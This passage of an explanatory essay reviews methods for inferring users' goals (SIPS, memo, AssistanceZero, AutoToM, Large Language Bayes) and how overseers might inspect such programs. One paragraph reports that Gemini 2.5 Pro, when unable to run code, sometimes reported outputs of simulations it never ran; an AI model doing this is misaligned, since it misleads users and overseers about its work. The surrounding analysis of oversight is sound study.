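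The program draws the batch at random, so the estimate varies. If only one of the ten guesses is shortening, the estimate is 57%, and if three are, it is 84%. About 11% of batches contain no guess of shortening, and then the estimate is zero whatever the user deletes, unless a later change brings the goal back. A larger batch makes such sampling errors rarer, but the program has to plan separately for each extra guess.

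### Assuming that people plan a little way ahead

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) combines this method with the assumption that people don't plan all the way to their goals. In its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the simulated person explores possible moves until a randomly chosen budget runs out, carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens. In the main tests, the budget averages 38 positions.

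The program saves work by extending each plan only as far as the person has got. Standard inverse reinforcement learning instead works out what to do in every situation, for every goal, before it interprets the first action.

The assumption also lets SIPS infer a person's goal from a plan that fails. In one gem puzzle, a player uses her first key on a door near the blue gem and then gets stuck, because she needed to collect two other keys first. This would be hard to explain with a method that assumes people always choose achievable plans. SIPS infers that she wanted the blue gem, since a person who plans only a few moves ahead could easily make that mistake.

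In her research statement, Zhi-Xuan says SIPS processes 10 to 75 actions a second on a single processor and is 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. She cites the 2020 paper for this, but its timings are slower and more mixed. The table shows the average seconds per action and, in brackets, the probability given to the true goal three quarters of the way through.

| Test | Goals | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with the person's route known in advance |
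|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 (0.62) | 0.16 (0.79) | 0.12 (0.81) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.86 (0.61) | 154 (0.33) | 7.01 (0.42) |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 (0.90) | 63.6 (0.21) | 2.12 (0.45) |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 28.0 (0.87) | 1,069 (0.05) | 6.00 (0.53) |

Even on the gem puzzle, the 2020 version handled little more than one action a second. Zhi-Xuan has since built a faster planning system, which may account for the difference. SIPS was about 180 times as fast as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the gems, 38 times as fast on intrusion detection and 15 times as fast on Block Words, but it was slower in the small taxi world.

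The accuracy comparison also needs care because, outside the taxi world, the researchers stopped the standard method's calculations before they converged, so its estimates stayed close to equal odds. The last column shows the results when they concentrated its computation on the situations the person would actually reach. No real assistant could do this, but it is a harder test for SIPS. That version was faster than SIPS in three of the four tests and, late in each test, more often ranked the true goal first, though it usually gave that goal a lower probability. SIPS's main advantage is that it needs no huge calculation before it starts.

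The work still increased with the number of goals, because the main tests used ten guesses per goal, and the largest set had 20 goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called the restriction to finite sets of goals an important limitation.

### Letting a learned model suggest the goals

Open-ended SIPS, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, doesn't start with a guess for every goal. They tested it on a harder version of Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower and the observer guesses the word. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Each puzzle has only about ten blocks but between 145 and 807 possible words.

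After each move, a small model of English spelling generates possible completions of the partial words on the table. This takes almost no time, because the model has learned which letters tend to go together and doesn't need to plan. SIPS then checks whether each completion explains the moves. If "ink" is on the table, "pink" is a likely completion. But if the person now puts a T on top of the P, she would have to take it off to spell "pink", so SIPS gives that word much less weight.

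The program also has to correct for the spelling model's habits. It gives each new guess the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g, \text{plans}, \text{actions})}{Q(g)}$$

where $P$ is the joint probability under the main program and $Q(g)$ is the probability that the spelling model would suggest word $g$. Suppose two words explain the moves equally well and have equal priors, but the model suggests one with a probability of 40% and the other with a probability of 4%. The first word comes up ten times as often, but each appearance counts for a tenth as much. Over many samples the two come out even.

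The next table compares the methods on a laptop, using the faster of two planning settings. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate across runs on the same evidence.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability given to the true word | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 samples | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
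| Open-ended SIPS, 10 samples | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 samples | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Spelling model alone, 50 samples | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The probabilities are low, but many words still fit the letters on the table for much of each puzzle. With more thorough planning, exact inference reached 0.186 and took 38 seconds per action, while open-ended SIPS with 50 samples reached 0.203 in under five seconds. Better planning raised accuracy more than extra samples did.

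Zhi-Xuan summarises the result as matching the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals, which is true on average, though the two methods may give different estimates in any one case. With two samples, the spread between runs is larger than the average probability, so an assistant could be fairly confident of the right word on one run and miss it on the next. Where the approximation scores higher than exact inference, a likely reason is that a small set of samples leans towards the words the spelling model rates most probable, which were often right in these puzzles.

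People seem to take similar shortcuts. In an experiment with 100 participants, their guesses overlapped more with those of open-ended SIPS using two samples (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with those of exact inference (0.31). The overlap between different groups of people was 0.44. These results support the method as an account of how people infer goals, but an assistant's developer has good reason to use more than two samples.

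English words are also an easy case, because anyone can learn from a word list which letters tend to follow which. An office assistant would need to know which edits tend to go together, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting this knowledge from large language models.

### Making exact inference much faster

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, kept the full list of hypotheses and sped up the calculation. Their language, memo, is for writing models of people who think about other people. An assistant's model of the user in the report example would look roughly like this:

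```
assistant: thinks[
    user: chooses(goal in Goals, wpp=prior(goal)),
    user: chooses(edit in Edits, wpp=exp(-cost(goal, edit)))
]
```

Here `wpp` means "with probability proportional to". Another line would specify which edit the assistant observes, and another `thinks` inside the brackets would describe what the user believes about the assistant. A reader can see whose beliefs each line describes, which is harder in a general-purpose language.

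The memo notation also prevents mistakes in which a program lets one person control or read another's mind. *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, by Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, gives the example of Zoe, who wants to go to a bar where she won't meet Ali. In WebPPL, an older probabilistic language, a programmer would naturally pick a bar for each of them and condition on the two being different. The program then reports no chance that they will meet, as if Zoe could also decide where Ali goes. memo tracks who makes each choice and rejects programs with this kind of mistake, so an overseer has one fewer kind of error to look for.

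memo gets its speed by turning the model into operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, put the typical gain at 100 to 1,000 times over previous approaches, with a quarter to a fifth as many lines as handwritten code. The project page for memo reports gains of 3,000 times or more in some cases. Researchers at nine universities use it, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, mostly to study how people reason rather than to build assistants.

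A large constant speed-up helps only a little when the work grows exponentially. If each level of "she thinks that I think" multiplies the work by ten, a thousandfold speed-up allows three more levels. If the goal is a set of yes-or-no decisions, it allows about ten more decisions. The project page says that memo can handle only a finite list of hypotheses and suggests other languages for unbounded ones. With an infinite list, memo can still use a finite part, such as the million shortest programs, and its answer is exact within that part.

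### An assistant that never lists the goals

Laidlaw and colleagues went far beyond these numbers with AssistanceZero, an algorithm for training assistants. They tested it in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. Only the user can see the blueprint of a house, so the assistant has to infer the design from what she builds. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each location can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

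AssistanceZero avoids listing houses by predicting the block type at each location separately. That takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, a large set of numbers but an easy one for a neural network to produce. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
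- a probability for each action the user might take next

The assistant chooses its actions by tree search. It simulates an action, draws a likely response from its predictions of the user, and repeats this for several moves. It scores each move using the block probabilities. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a block with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6. During training, the network learns to choose the actions selected by the search.

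Separating prediction from action greatly improved the results. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn both from the reward alone, built at most about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated user's building actions from 200 to 158. The task is also easier than one would expect from the number of possible houses, since an assistant can dig a foundation without knowing much about the rest of the design.

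The simulated user had to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a model that roughly followed the Boltzmann rule, but it built 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Assistants trained with such reward-driven models did worst. For the version they tested with people, the researchers replaced this one-line rule about people with another neural network, which imitates recorded players, and added some planning. The resulting model built 26% in the same time.

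Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three assistants: AssistanceZero, an assistant trained by imitation, and an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove other wrong blocks itself. These are good results for a small study, though Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply to the game.

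An overseer could still read much of this assistant's belief about the goal. The screen could show the block probabilities as a house, solid where the network is confident and blurred where it isn't. She could also see what the assistant expects the user to do next, and replay a session with a correction removed to see how much that correction changed the prediction.

The picture would not show how the blocks depend on each other. Suppose the user has built a wall three blocks high, and the network gives each of the ten blocks in a possible fourth row a 50% chance. The row might be all or nothing, which leaves two possible walls, or each block might be independent of the others, which leaves 1,024. The picture would be the same in both cases, but in the first, a single question would be enough to identify the wall. The network also has no written prior, because what it has learned about houses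 is in its weights.

The readable probabilities may also have little effect on the final choice. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. Without the search, it takes its actions straight from the first output. The block probabilities come from the same network and helped to train that output, but the assistant no longer uses them to choose its actions.

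### Errors that the program's text doesn't show

With exact inference, anyone who has the program and the evidence can work out the estimate the assistant should have. Sampling prevents this, because the estimate also depends on which goals happened to be sampled.

In one Block Words puzzle, the word was "chump", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the moves so that "jump" and "hump" would look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step. Open-ended SIPS with two samples largely missed it until the twelfth and last step, as did most people. An overseer reading the program would have found a sound rule for interpreting the moves and a dictionary that included "chump" with a reasonable prior. But the spelling model had rarely generated the word, and the program can't give weight to a goal that hasn't been generated.

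Running the inference again with different random draws reveals some of these errors, but repeated runs can all miss the same goal. Suppose the suggesting model proposes a goal once in 1,000 attempts, and the program draws 20 suggestions at each of ten steps. Then 82% of runs would miss the goal entirely. Five separate runs would all miss it 37% of the time, and an overseer might take their agreement as evidence that the estimate is reliable. She therefore also needs to examine the suggesting model and see which goals it proposed in the session.

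An overseer working from a log, unlike the assistant, doesn't have to keep up with the user. Seven seconds per action is too slow for live help but acceptable in an audit, so for a few hundred goals she can run the exact calculation and compare. If each goal took just as long, the calculation would take at least an hour per action for the 390,625 ways of laying the larger table.

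## Can language models write these programs for open-ended requests?

Every program described so far works only in a setting that someone prepared for it. CLIPS needs code for keys, doors and gems, and open-ended SIPS needs a list of English words. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an important limit of such models in general. Each model can reason only with the variables it contains.

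Suppose the user with the report types "clean this up, the client gets it at noon". A colleague would probably realise that the reviewers' comments must be deleted. The five-line program has no variable for clients and no goal that involves comments, so it can't use the second half of her sentence. A programmer could add both, but the next user might mention a journal's word limit or a manager who hates bullet points, and nobody can write variables and goals for every such detail in advance.

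The text that language models train on covers clients, word limits and managers. CLIPS already uses a language model to estimate how people phrase commands, and newer systems also have one choose the variables, list the hypotheses and fill in the other probabilities. For the client's report, it might write this (invented) program:

```
goal  ~ choose(proofread: 0.3, reformat: 0.2, shorten: 0.1, remove_comments: 0.4)
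words ~ say(goal)
observe words = "clean this up"
return goal
```

If people who want comments removed say "clean this up" 30% of the time, and the other probabilities in the original table stay the same, the estimate is 44% for removing the comments and 30% for reformatting, so the previously missing goal is now the most likely. But if the language model had given that goal a prior probability of 0.1 instead of 0.4, and scaled up the others in proportion, removing the comments would get only 12%. An overseer would therefore want to know where the 0.4 came from.

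### A new program for each situation

Wong and colleagues built the Model Synthesis Architecture to test the theory that people make a small mental model of each new situation instead of consulting one enormous model of the world. In the architecture, a language model writes the small model as a probabilistic program, and a standard algorithm runs it.

The system was tested on short stories about sports tournaments. In one story, Kay beats Avery in the first tug-of-war match but pulls a shoulder muscle "that limited their pulling output going forward". The system handles a story like this in five steps.

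1. The language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code. The injury becomes a condition that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1, written with a function that doesn't exist yet.
2. It describes in plain English the background knowledge that seems relevant, and lists which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, and the language model also scores the results so that the system can keep the best one.
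3. It turns the winning description into a program that defines all the missing functions.
4. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer.
5. It computes the answers by guess-and-check, the method described earlier for the five-line program.

The prompts contain worked examples from other sports, but never a finished program for the sport in the story. In the program for Kay's story, an athlete has a 5% chance of straining a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their normal strength. In another program, an energy drink makes an athlete 30% stronger. The stories give none of these figures, so the language model supplied them.

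Wong and colleagues asked people and the system the same eight questions about each story, such as how strong an athlete is and who would win a new match. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the stories explained how strength and effort combine to decide a match. In the second, with 80 people, readers had to work this out for themselves. In the third, with 20 people, the stories included a detail that another participant had made up, such as Kay's injury.

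The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model behind the system, matched people less well when it answered the questions itself, either directly or after reasoning in words. The gap was largest in the third experiment and small in the biathlon stories. From a preliminary look at the answers, the researchers think the language model overreacted to surprises. After one unexpected loss, it often reversed its estimate of who was faster, even when all the other results supported the original estimate. An assistant with the same tendency might drop a well-supported estimate because of one stray edit.

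This is good evidence that a language model can write sensible programs for situations that nobody prepared in advance, but the range of situations was limited. Participants wrote 81 extra details, and the researchers kept nine, each about a single athlete, and left out general conditions such as rain. The experiments also measured agreement with people's judgments about athletes, so they don't show how often such a program would be right about what a user wants.

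### Adding variables until the answer is clear

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model less freedom. It answers questions about what people believe and want by assembling each model from a short list of variables, including what the person sees, believes, wants and does. The language model selects the variables each question needs.

One story used to test AutoToM is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she then starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

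1. The language model extracts the events from the story and puts them in order.
2. It proposes the smallest model that might answer the question. For Kavya, this contains the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the system drops the implausible ones.
4. It estimates each probability the model needs, such as the chance that Kavya believes the roses are fresh if she didn't see the damage. The system combines these by Bayes' rule.
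5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system tries adding each of the remaining variables and keeps the one that helps most. If none helps enough, it brings in an earlier event and tries again.

The smallest model gives a 50% chance that Kavya believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her action and goal. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly make it from damaged roses, so starting the bouquet suggests that Kavya thinks the roses are fresh.

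The system decides whether to continue by scoring each model $M$ on the question $q$:

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid \text{evidence})\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which measures its uncertainty, and $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables, each of which lowers the score by a small amount $\alpha$. Kavya's first model has an entropy of 0.693, the value for even odds between two answers, and a penalty of 0.04 for its hidden variables. Its score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. With the same penalty, it would have passed if the probability of either answer had reached about 64%.

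Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, researchers chose the variables by hand and GPT-4o did the rest.

| Test set | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | Variables chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
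| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

The biggest improvement was on MMToM-QA, which has long descriptions of people looking for things in an apartment. On these tests, choosing the variables automatically instead of having human modellers choose them lowered scores by less than two percentage points on average.

The scoring rule is more worrying for an assistant, because it rewards certainty. Kavya's question has a right answer that the story makes clear, but "clean this up" may be ambiguous. The original estimate of 52% for shortening, 26% for reformatting and 22% for proofreading has an entropy of 1.02. With Kavya's threshold, AutoToM would look for more variables to make this estimate more certain. Looking further is reasonable, but a system that tries several variables and keeps whichever makes it most confident will tend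 to become overconfident, much like a scientist who runs several analyses and reports the most striking one. The scores in the table wouldn't reveal this overconfidence, because they measure accuracy, not calibration.

### Averaging over a thousand programs

A language model can write different programs for the same problem, and there is often no obvious way to tell which is best. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, proposes using all of them and giving more weight to those that predict the data well. If $t$ is a description of the problem, $x$ the data, $m$ a program and $z$ the quantity of interest, then

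$$P(z \mid x,t) = \sum_m P(m \mid x,t)\,P(z \mid x,m), \qquad P(m \mid x,t) \propto P(m \mid t)\,P(x \mid m)$$

$P(m \mid t)$ is the probability that the language model writes program $m$, and $P(x \mid m)$ is the probability of the data if that program is correct. The system collects a large batch of programs from the language model. Programs the model is more likely to write appear more often in the batch, which already accounts for $P(m \mid t)$, so the system only needs to weight each program by $P(x \mid m)$.

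In one test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs to predict whether it would rain the next day, given records for 22 days. It had rained on eight of those days, including the last three. Of the programs, 960 worked. Many treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain near 36%. Others modeled each day as likely to resemble the one before and put the chance near 67%. A plain average of all the programs gave 57%. The weighted average gave 79%, because one program that used several previous days fit the data so much better than the rest that it dominated the result.

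The share of programs that worked fell sharply on harder problems. It was 55% for a problem about opinion polls and about 1% for one about the density of gold along a rod, for which Domke generated 16,384 programs. Weighting clearly beat the plain average on the larger gold dataset, but it gave no obvious improvement for the polls or for a problem about city temperatures.

These problems all involved data analysis, but the method would also work for goals. Suppose the language model writes two programs for the report, again with invented numbers. Program A is the original, and Program B adds the goal of removing confidential passages, with a prior of 10%, and scales down the other priors. In B, someone with this goal says "clean this up" 20% of the time and deletes two paragraphs 70% of the time. The observed words and deletion have a probability of 2.3% under A and 3.5% under B, so A gets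 40% of the weight and B gets 60%. The combined estimate gives a probability of 40% to shortening and 24% to removing confidential passages, which A doesn't include as a goal.

Twenty-two days of weather data could strongly favour one program, but here one remark and one edit favour B over A by only 1.5 to 1. Early in a conversation, the estimate therefore depends mostly on which kinds of program the language model tends to write. An overseer often can't look up that tendency because, as Domke points out, some companies don't release their models' probabilities, and a model that reasons before it writes can reach the same program through many different chains of reasoning.

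Chance also affects the results, as it does when a program samples goals. A new batch of programs might contain nothing like the one that won in the rain problem.

### Asking the model directly

In early 2025, this machinery was often needed for accuracy because language models often gave poor estimates when asked directly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) compares direct answers with a hybrid in which the language model predicts what a person would do under each of 20 hypotheses and ordinary arithmetic applies Bayes' rule. In one test, someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one. The obvious explanation is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The hybrid, using GPT-4o, gave this explanation a probability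 of 48%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1% when asked directly and 12% when told to reason step by step.

On 300 questions about goals from MMToM-QA, the hybrid scored 67.5% with GPT-4, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. Gelpí and colleagues also included an open-ended example where the language model had to come up with the hypotheses itself. In the example, Alice eats four meals, three of them plain food that she chose only because she was ill or had few options. The hybrid assigned 37% probability to Thai and Indian food, two of her true preferences. When the language model answered directly, it assigned them 5% and put most of the probability on plain or comfort food.

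The hybrid did better partly because it calculated correctly, but this already mattered less for better models. When Gelpí and colleagues had the language model apply Bayes' rule itself, using likelihoods it had already written down, some of the smaller models did much worse, but GPT-4o did just as well.

By October 2026, even fairly small models could do much harder calculations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, exact rules for how each class behaves in six experiments, and the experimental results. Without reasoning, every model departed far from Bayes' rule and gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact calculation would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact posterior, and the larger version of Gemma 4 identified the right class as accurately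 as the exact method.

A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference method. An overseer who read only its answers might not have noticed that some simulations were made up, but this would have been obvious from a log of the code it ran.

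So arithmetic is no longer a good reason to stop a language model from applying Bayes' rule, provided the model can reason and run code. But the protein problems supplied all the probabilities, whereas an assistant has to come up with its own. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events, such as whether a film's rating would pass various levels, and checked whether the answers could all belong to one set of beliefs. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers usually clashed in more than half of the tests. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers clashed in 10% of tests and Gemma 4's in one test out of 30. Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid queries the language model separately for each hypothesis, so its likelihoods may also be inconsistent, and this would not be visible in the posterior.

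Recovering unstated goals also remained difficult for small open models. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, wrote 500 planning problems in which a simulated user has told a robot only some of her goals and is wrong about the starting situation. The language model is given her plan and the facts she is wrong about, and must name all her goals. Qwen 3.5 27B gave a complete and correct list in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the problem type, and Gemma 4 26B did so in 4% to 31%. None of the models asked a question without being told to.

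When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask the user questions, Gemma 4's score on problems about stacking blocks rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen 3.5's score on problems about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. The share of Qwen 3.5's answers that included goals the user didn't have also rose, from 5% to 34%. Another language model played the user and sometimes gave wrong answers, which may partly explain these results.

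A robot study suggests that explicit goal inference can still help in practice, though its five participants are too few to settle much. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), each participant built a structure with a robot, and each partner saw the target from only one side. For every view the person might have, a language model predicted what they would do, and the system compared these predictions with what they did. The pairs needed fewer steps and people trusted the robot more than when the same system ran without this inference.

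None of these papers tests a frontier model from late 2026, and the older comparisons are probably out of date. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B are far behind current systems, and by mid-2025 o3 had already matched an explicit program on some of the gem puzzles. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to get better both at answering directly and at writing programs, but it is unclear which approach would improve more. Writing out a program may therefore no longer make the estimate more accurate. The stronger argument for writing one is that people can inspect it. Filbry and colleagues think the strict frameworks around language models may no longer be necessary, but they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, partly so that people can check it.

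### What an overseer can still read

A program written by a language model shows an overseer most of what a hand-written one would, but much less of the explanation behind it.

| Part of the estimate | What stays readable | What becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and goals | Their names, and the full list | Why the language model chose these, and what it left out |
| Dependencies | Which variables affect which | Why it connected them in this way |
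| Probabilities | Every number that enters the calculation | What the numbers rest on |
| Posterior | How it follows from the numbers | Whether another attempt would have produced a different program |

The readable parts of a program are valuable because they let people find mistaken assumptions. In one of the canoe-racing stories, Quinn is a newcomer entering his first competition. The language model's program defines an inexperienced racer as someone with both low strength and low effort. If Quinn is inexperienced, this definition excludes the possibility that he is a strong rower who is new to canoes. A reader can see this mistake in the code. If the language model had only given Quinn a low chance of winning, the same assumption could have affected the number without anyone noticing.

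The three designs favor one set of variables over another for different reasons, none fully satisfying. AutoToM includes a variable because it made the answer more certain. Large Language Bayes gives a program a high weight because it fit the data. The Model Synthesis Architecture uses the description that the language model scored highest, which leaves unexplained why that description got the highest score.

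The probabilities are even harder to justify. An overseer can ask a programmer why an energy drink should make someone 30% stronger, and the programmer may have a source or admit to guessing. A language model will also give a reason, but it may not be the real one. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses. An assistant might take small errors in a user's English as a sign that the user always wants proofreading. An overseer could object to this assumption if the program had a variable for it, but would be much less likely to notice it if it only raised the prior for proofreading from 0.3 to 0.5.

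The language model may also use the same evidence twice. In the Model Synthesis Architecture, it reads the match results before it writes the background assumptions. Suppose it likewise reads that the user deleted two paragraphs of the report, and therefore sets the prior for shortening at 50% instead of 20%. The program then counts the deletion again, and the estimate rises from 52% to 81%. If an overseer removes the deletion to measure its effect, the estimate for shortening falls to 27%, not to the original 8%, because the prior still reflects the deletion. The program would therefore fail the test of tracing an estimate to its evidence, even though every line looks reasonable.

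Domke's method largely avoids this problem, because the language model sees a description of the data but not the data themselves. An assistant could partly copy this by hiding the user's edits from the model until the program is finished, but the model would still need to see her request to know what the program should be about.

### Can someone review the program?

Because the program is text, a person or a second language model can review it before the assistant acts, which would catch some errors. Wong and colleagues found several by reading the code. In some cases, the English description said that a team's speed was the average of its members' speeds, but the program didn't calculate an average. The language model also struggled with injuries that affect only later matches until the researchers gave it a ready-made function for this.

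Even the corrected code for Kay's shoulder injury may not match the description. In the description, the injury weakens Kay in later matches, but the code calls a function named `any_previous_time_inclusive`, which suggests that it counts the current match too. If so, the program assumes that Kay beat Avery at 70% strength, which makes Kay seem stronger than the description implies. The system's final check wouldn't catch this because it only tests whether the program runs.

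A missing goal, such as removing comments, will be harder for reviewers to notice because they have to think of it themselves. A second language model could suggest more goals, but it may have learned from much the same text as the first. Suppose the first model leaves out the user's real goal in 10% of requests. If the second model catches nine out of ten of these omissions, the goal is still missing in 1% of requests. If the two models mostly miss the same goals and the second catches only two out of ten omissions, the goal is still missing in 8% of requests.

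Disputed numbers are also difficult to replace. The robot that Mangalindan and colleagues built uses fixed rules to reject any move that would leave a block unsupported and to report exactly what is wrong. No such rule can show that 40% is the wrong prior for removing comments. A developer could check that number against records of many similar requests, but the language model is most useful when no such records exist.

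Checking these programs would also take a lot of reading. A person can study a hand-written program once and rely on it for every user, but these systems write a new program for each request. An office worker who makes 200 requests a day would need ten hours to review the programs at three minutes each. Large Language Bayes can produce a thousand programs for a single question. When one program has nearly all the weight, as in the rain problem, reading that one may be enough, but in a problem about a possibly biased coin, many programs contributed to the answer.

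A developer could instead have a language model draft programs for common kinds of request, have people correct them, and then leave them fixed. One careful review would then cover thousands of uses. The assistant would again work only in prepared domains, though preparing each one would take much less effort. It would still need a way to recognise a request that none of its programs fits.

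## How well do explicit programs describe what people actually do?

Whether a person or a language model writes the program, it contains assumptions about how people behave, such as the Boltzmann rule or a figure for how often someone who wants a shorter report deletes paragraphs. Researchers test these assumptions in two ways that are easy to confuse. They compare the program's estimate of what a person wants with onlookers' judgments, or they compare its predictions of behavior with what people do.

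Suppose the user deletes two paragraphs from a report because she means to paste them into another. A colleague watching her screen would probably guess that she wants to shorten the report. The five-line program gives the same answer, so it agrees with the colleague but is wrong about what the user wants. Another program might correctly predict that people who delete two paragraphs usually go on to delete a third, but contain no account of what she wants.

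### Agreement with onlookers

Much of the evidence for inverse planning comes from studies in which people judged the goals or beliefs of a figure they watched. In the 2009 study by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, participants watched a figure move through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of several marked goals. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), participants watched an animated student look for lunch among food trucks, some of them out of sight, and judged which truck he liked best and what he had expected to find. In both studies, a program based on the assumption that the figure planned sensibly gave answers close to the participants'. But the figures were animations, so they had no real goals against which to check the program's answers or the participants'.

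CLIPS's close agreement with its average rater is mostly the same kind of evidence, as is the match between people's judgments about athletes and the programs that Wong and colleagues generated. This agreement is useful in an assistant because users can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a system that reads a situation as a person would. But the system also makes the mistakes a person would. People misjudged the goal in about a fifth of Saad and colleagues' gem puzzles, and a program that copied them perfectly would have too.

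People systematically expect others to act more rationally than they do, and language models seem to have picked up the same mistake. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 simulate and predict people's choices, then compared the results with a large dataset of real decisions. The models' simulated and predicted choices were more rational than the real ones. The paper concludes that the models' implicit picture of decision-making is closer to how people expect others to act than to how they actually act. If such a model fills in the likelihoods in a program about the user, the resulting estimate could look right to people reviewing it and still be based on wrong numbers.

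These models date from 2024, and later studies of the choices models make for themselves have had mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* finds that reasoning pushes models towards maximising expected value, and that they give losses little of the extra weight that people do. In economic experiments by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people did, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. Neither result shows whether the problem that Liu and colleagues found has gone away, because a model's own choices may differ from its predictions about people.

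### Predicting people's choices

Short explicit models do less well when researchers test them on behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving risk. The network captured regularities that 21 existing theories had all missed. It rediscovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. It also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on its context in ways nobody had formalised.

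That second finding is hard to reconcile with the Boltzmann rule. Under the rule, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the costs of those two actions, so adding a third option never changes which of the two someone prefers. A programmer can add such effects by hand, but only after someone has noticed them.

The broadest comparison so far involves Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments and wrote out each session as text. The data covered 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the participants' responses, not the surrounding text, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

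Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 established models, most of them short equations for tasks such as learning which of two slot machines pays better. Like the Boltzmann rule, many of these models turn values into choice probabilities using a single number for noise. They scored every model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people did. The table converts these scores into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's actual choice.

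| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Model written for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Two-option task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

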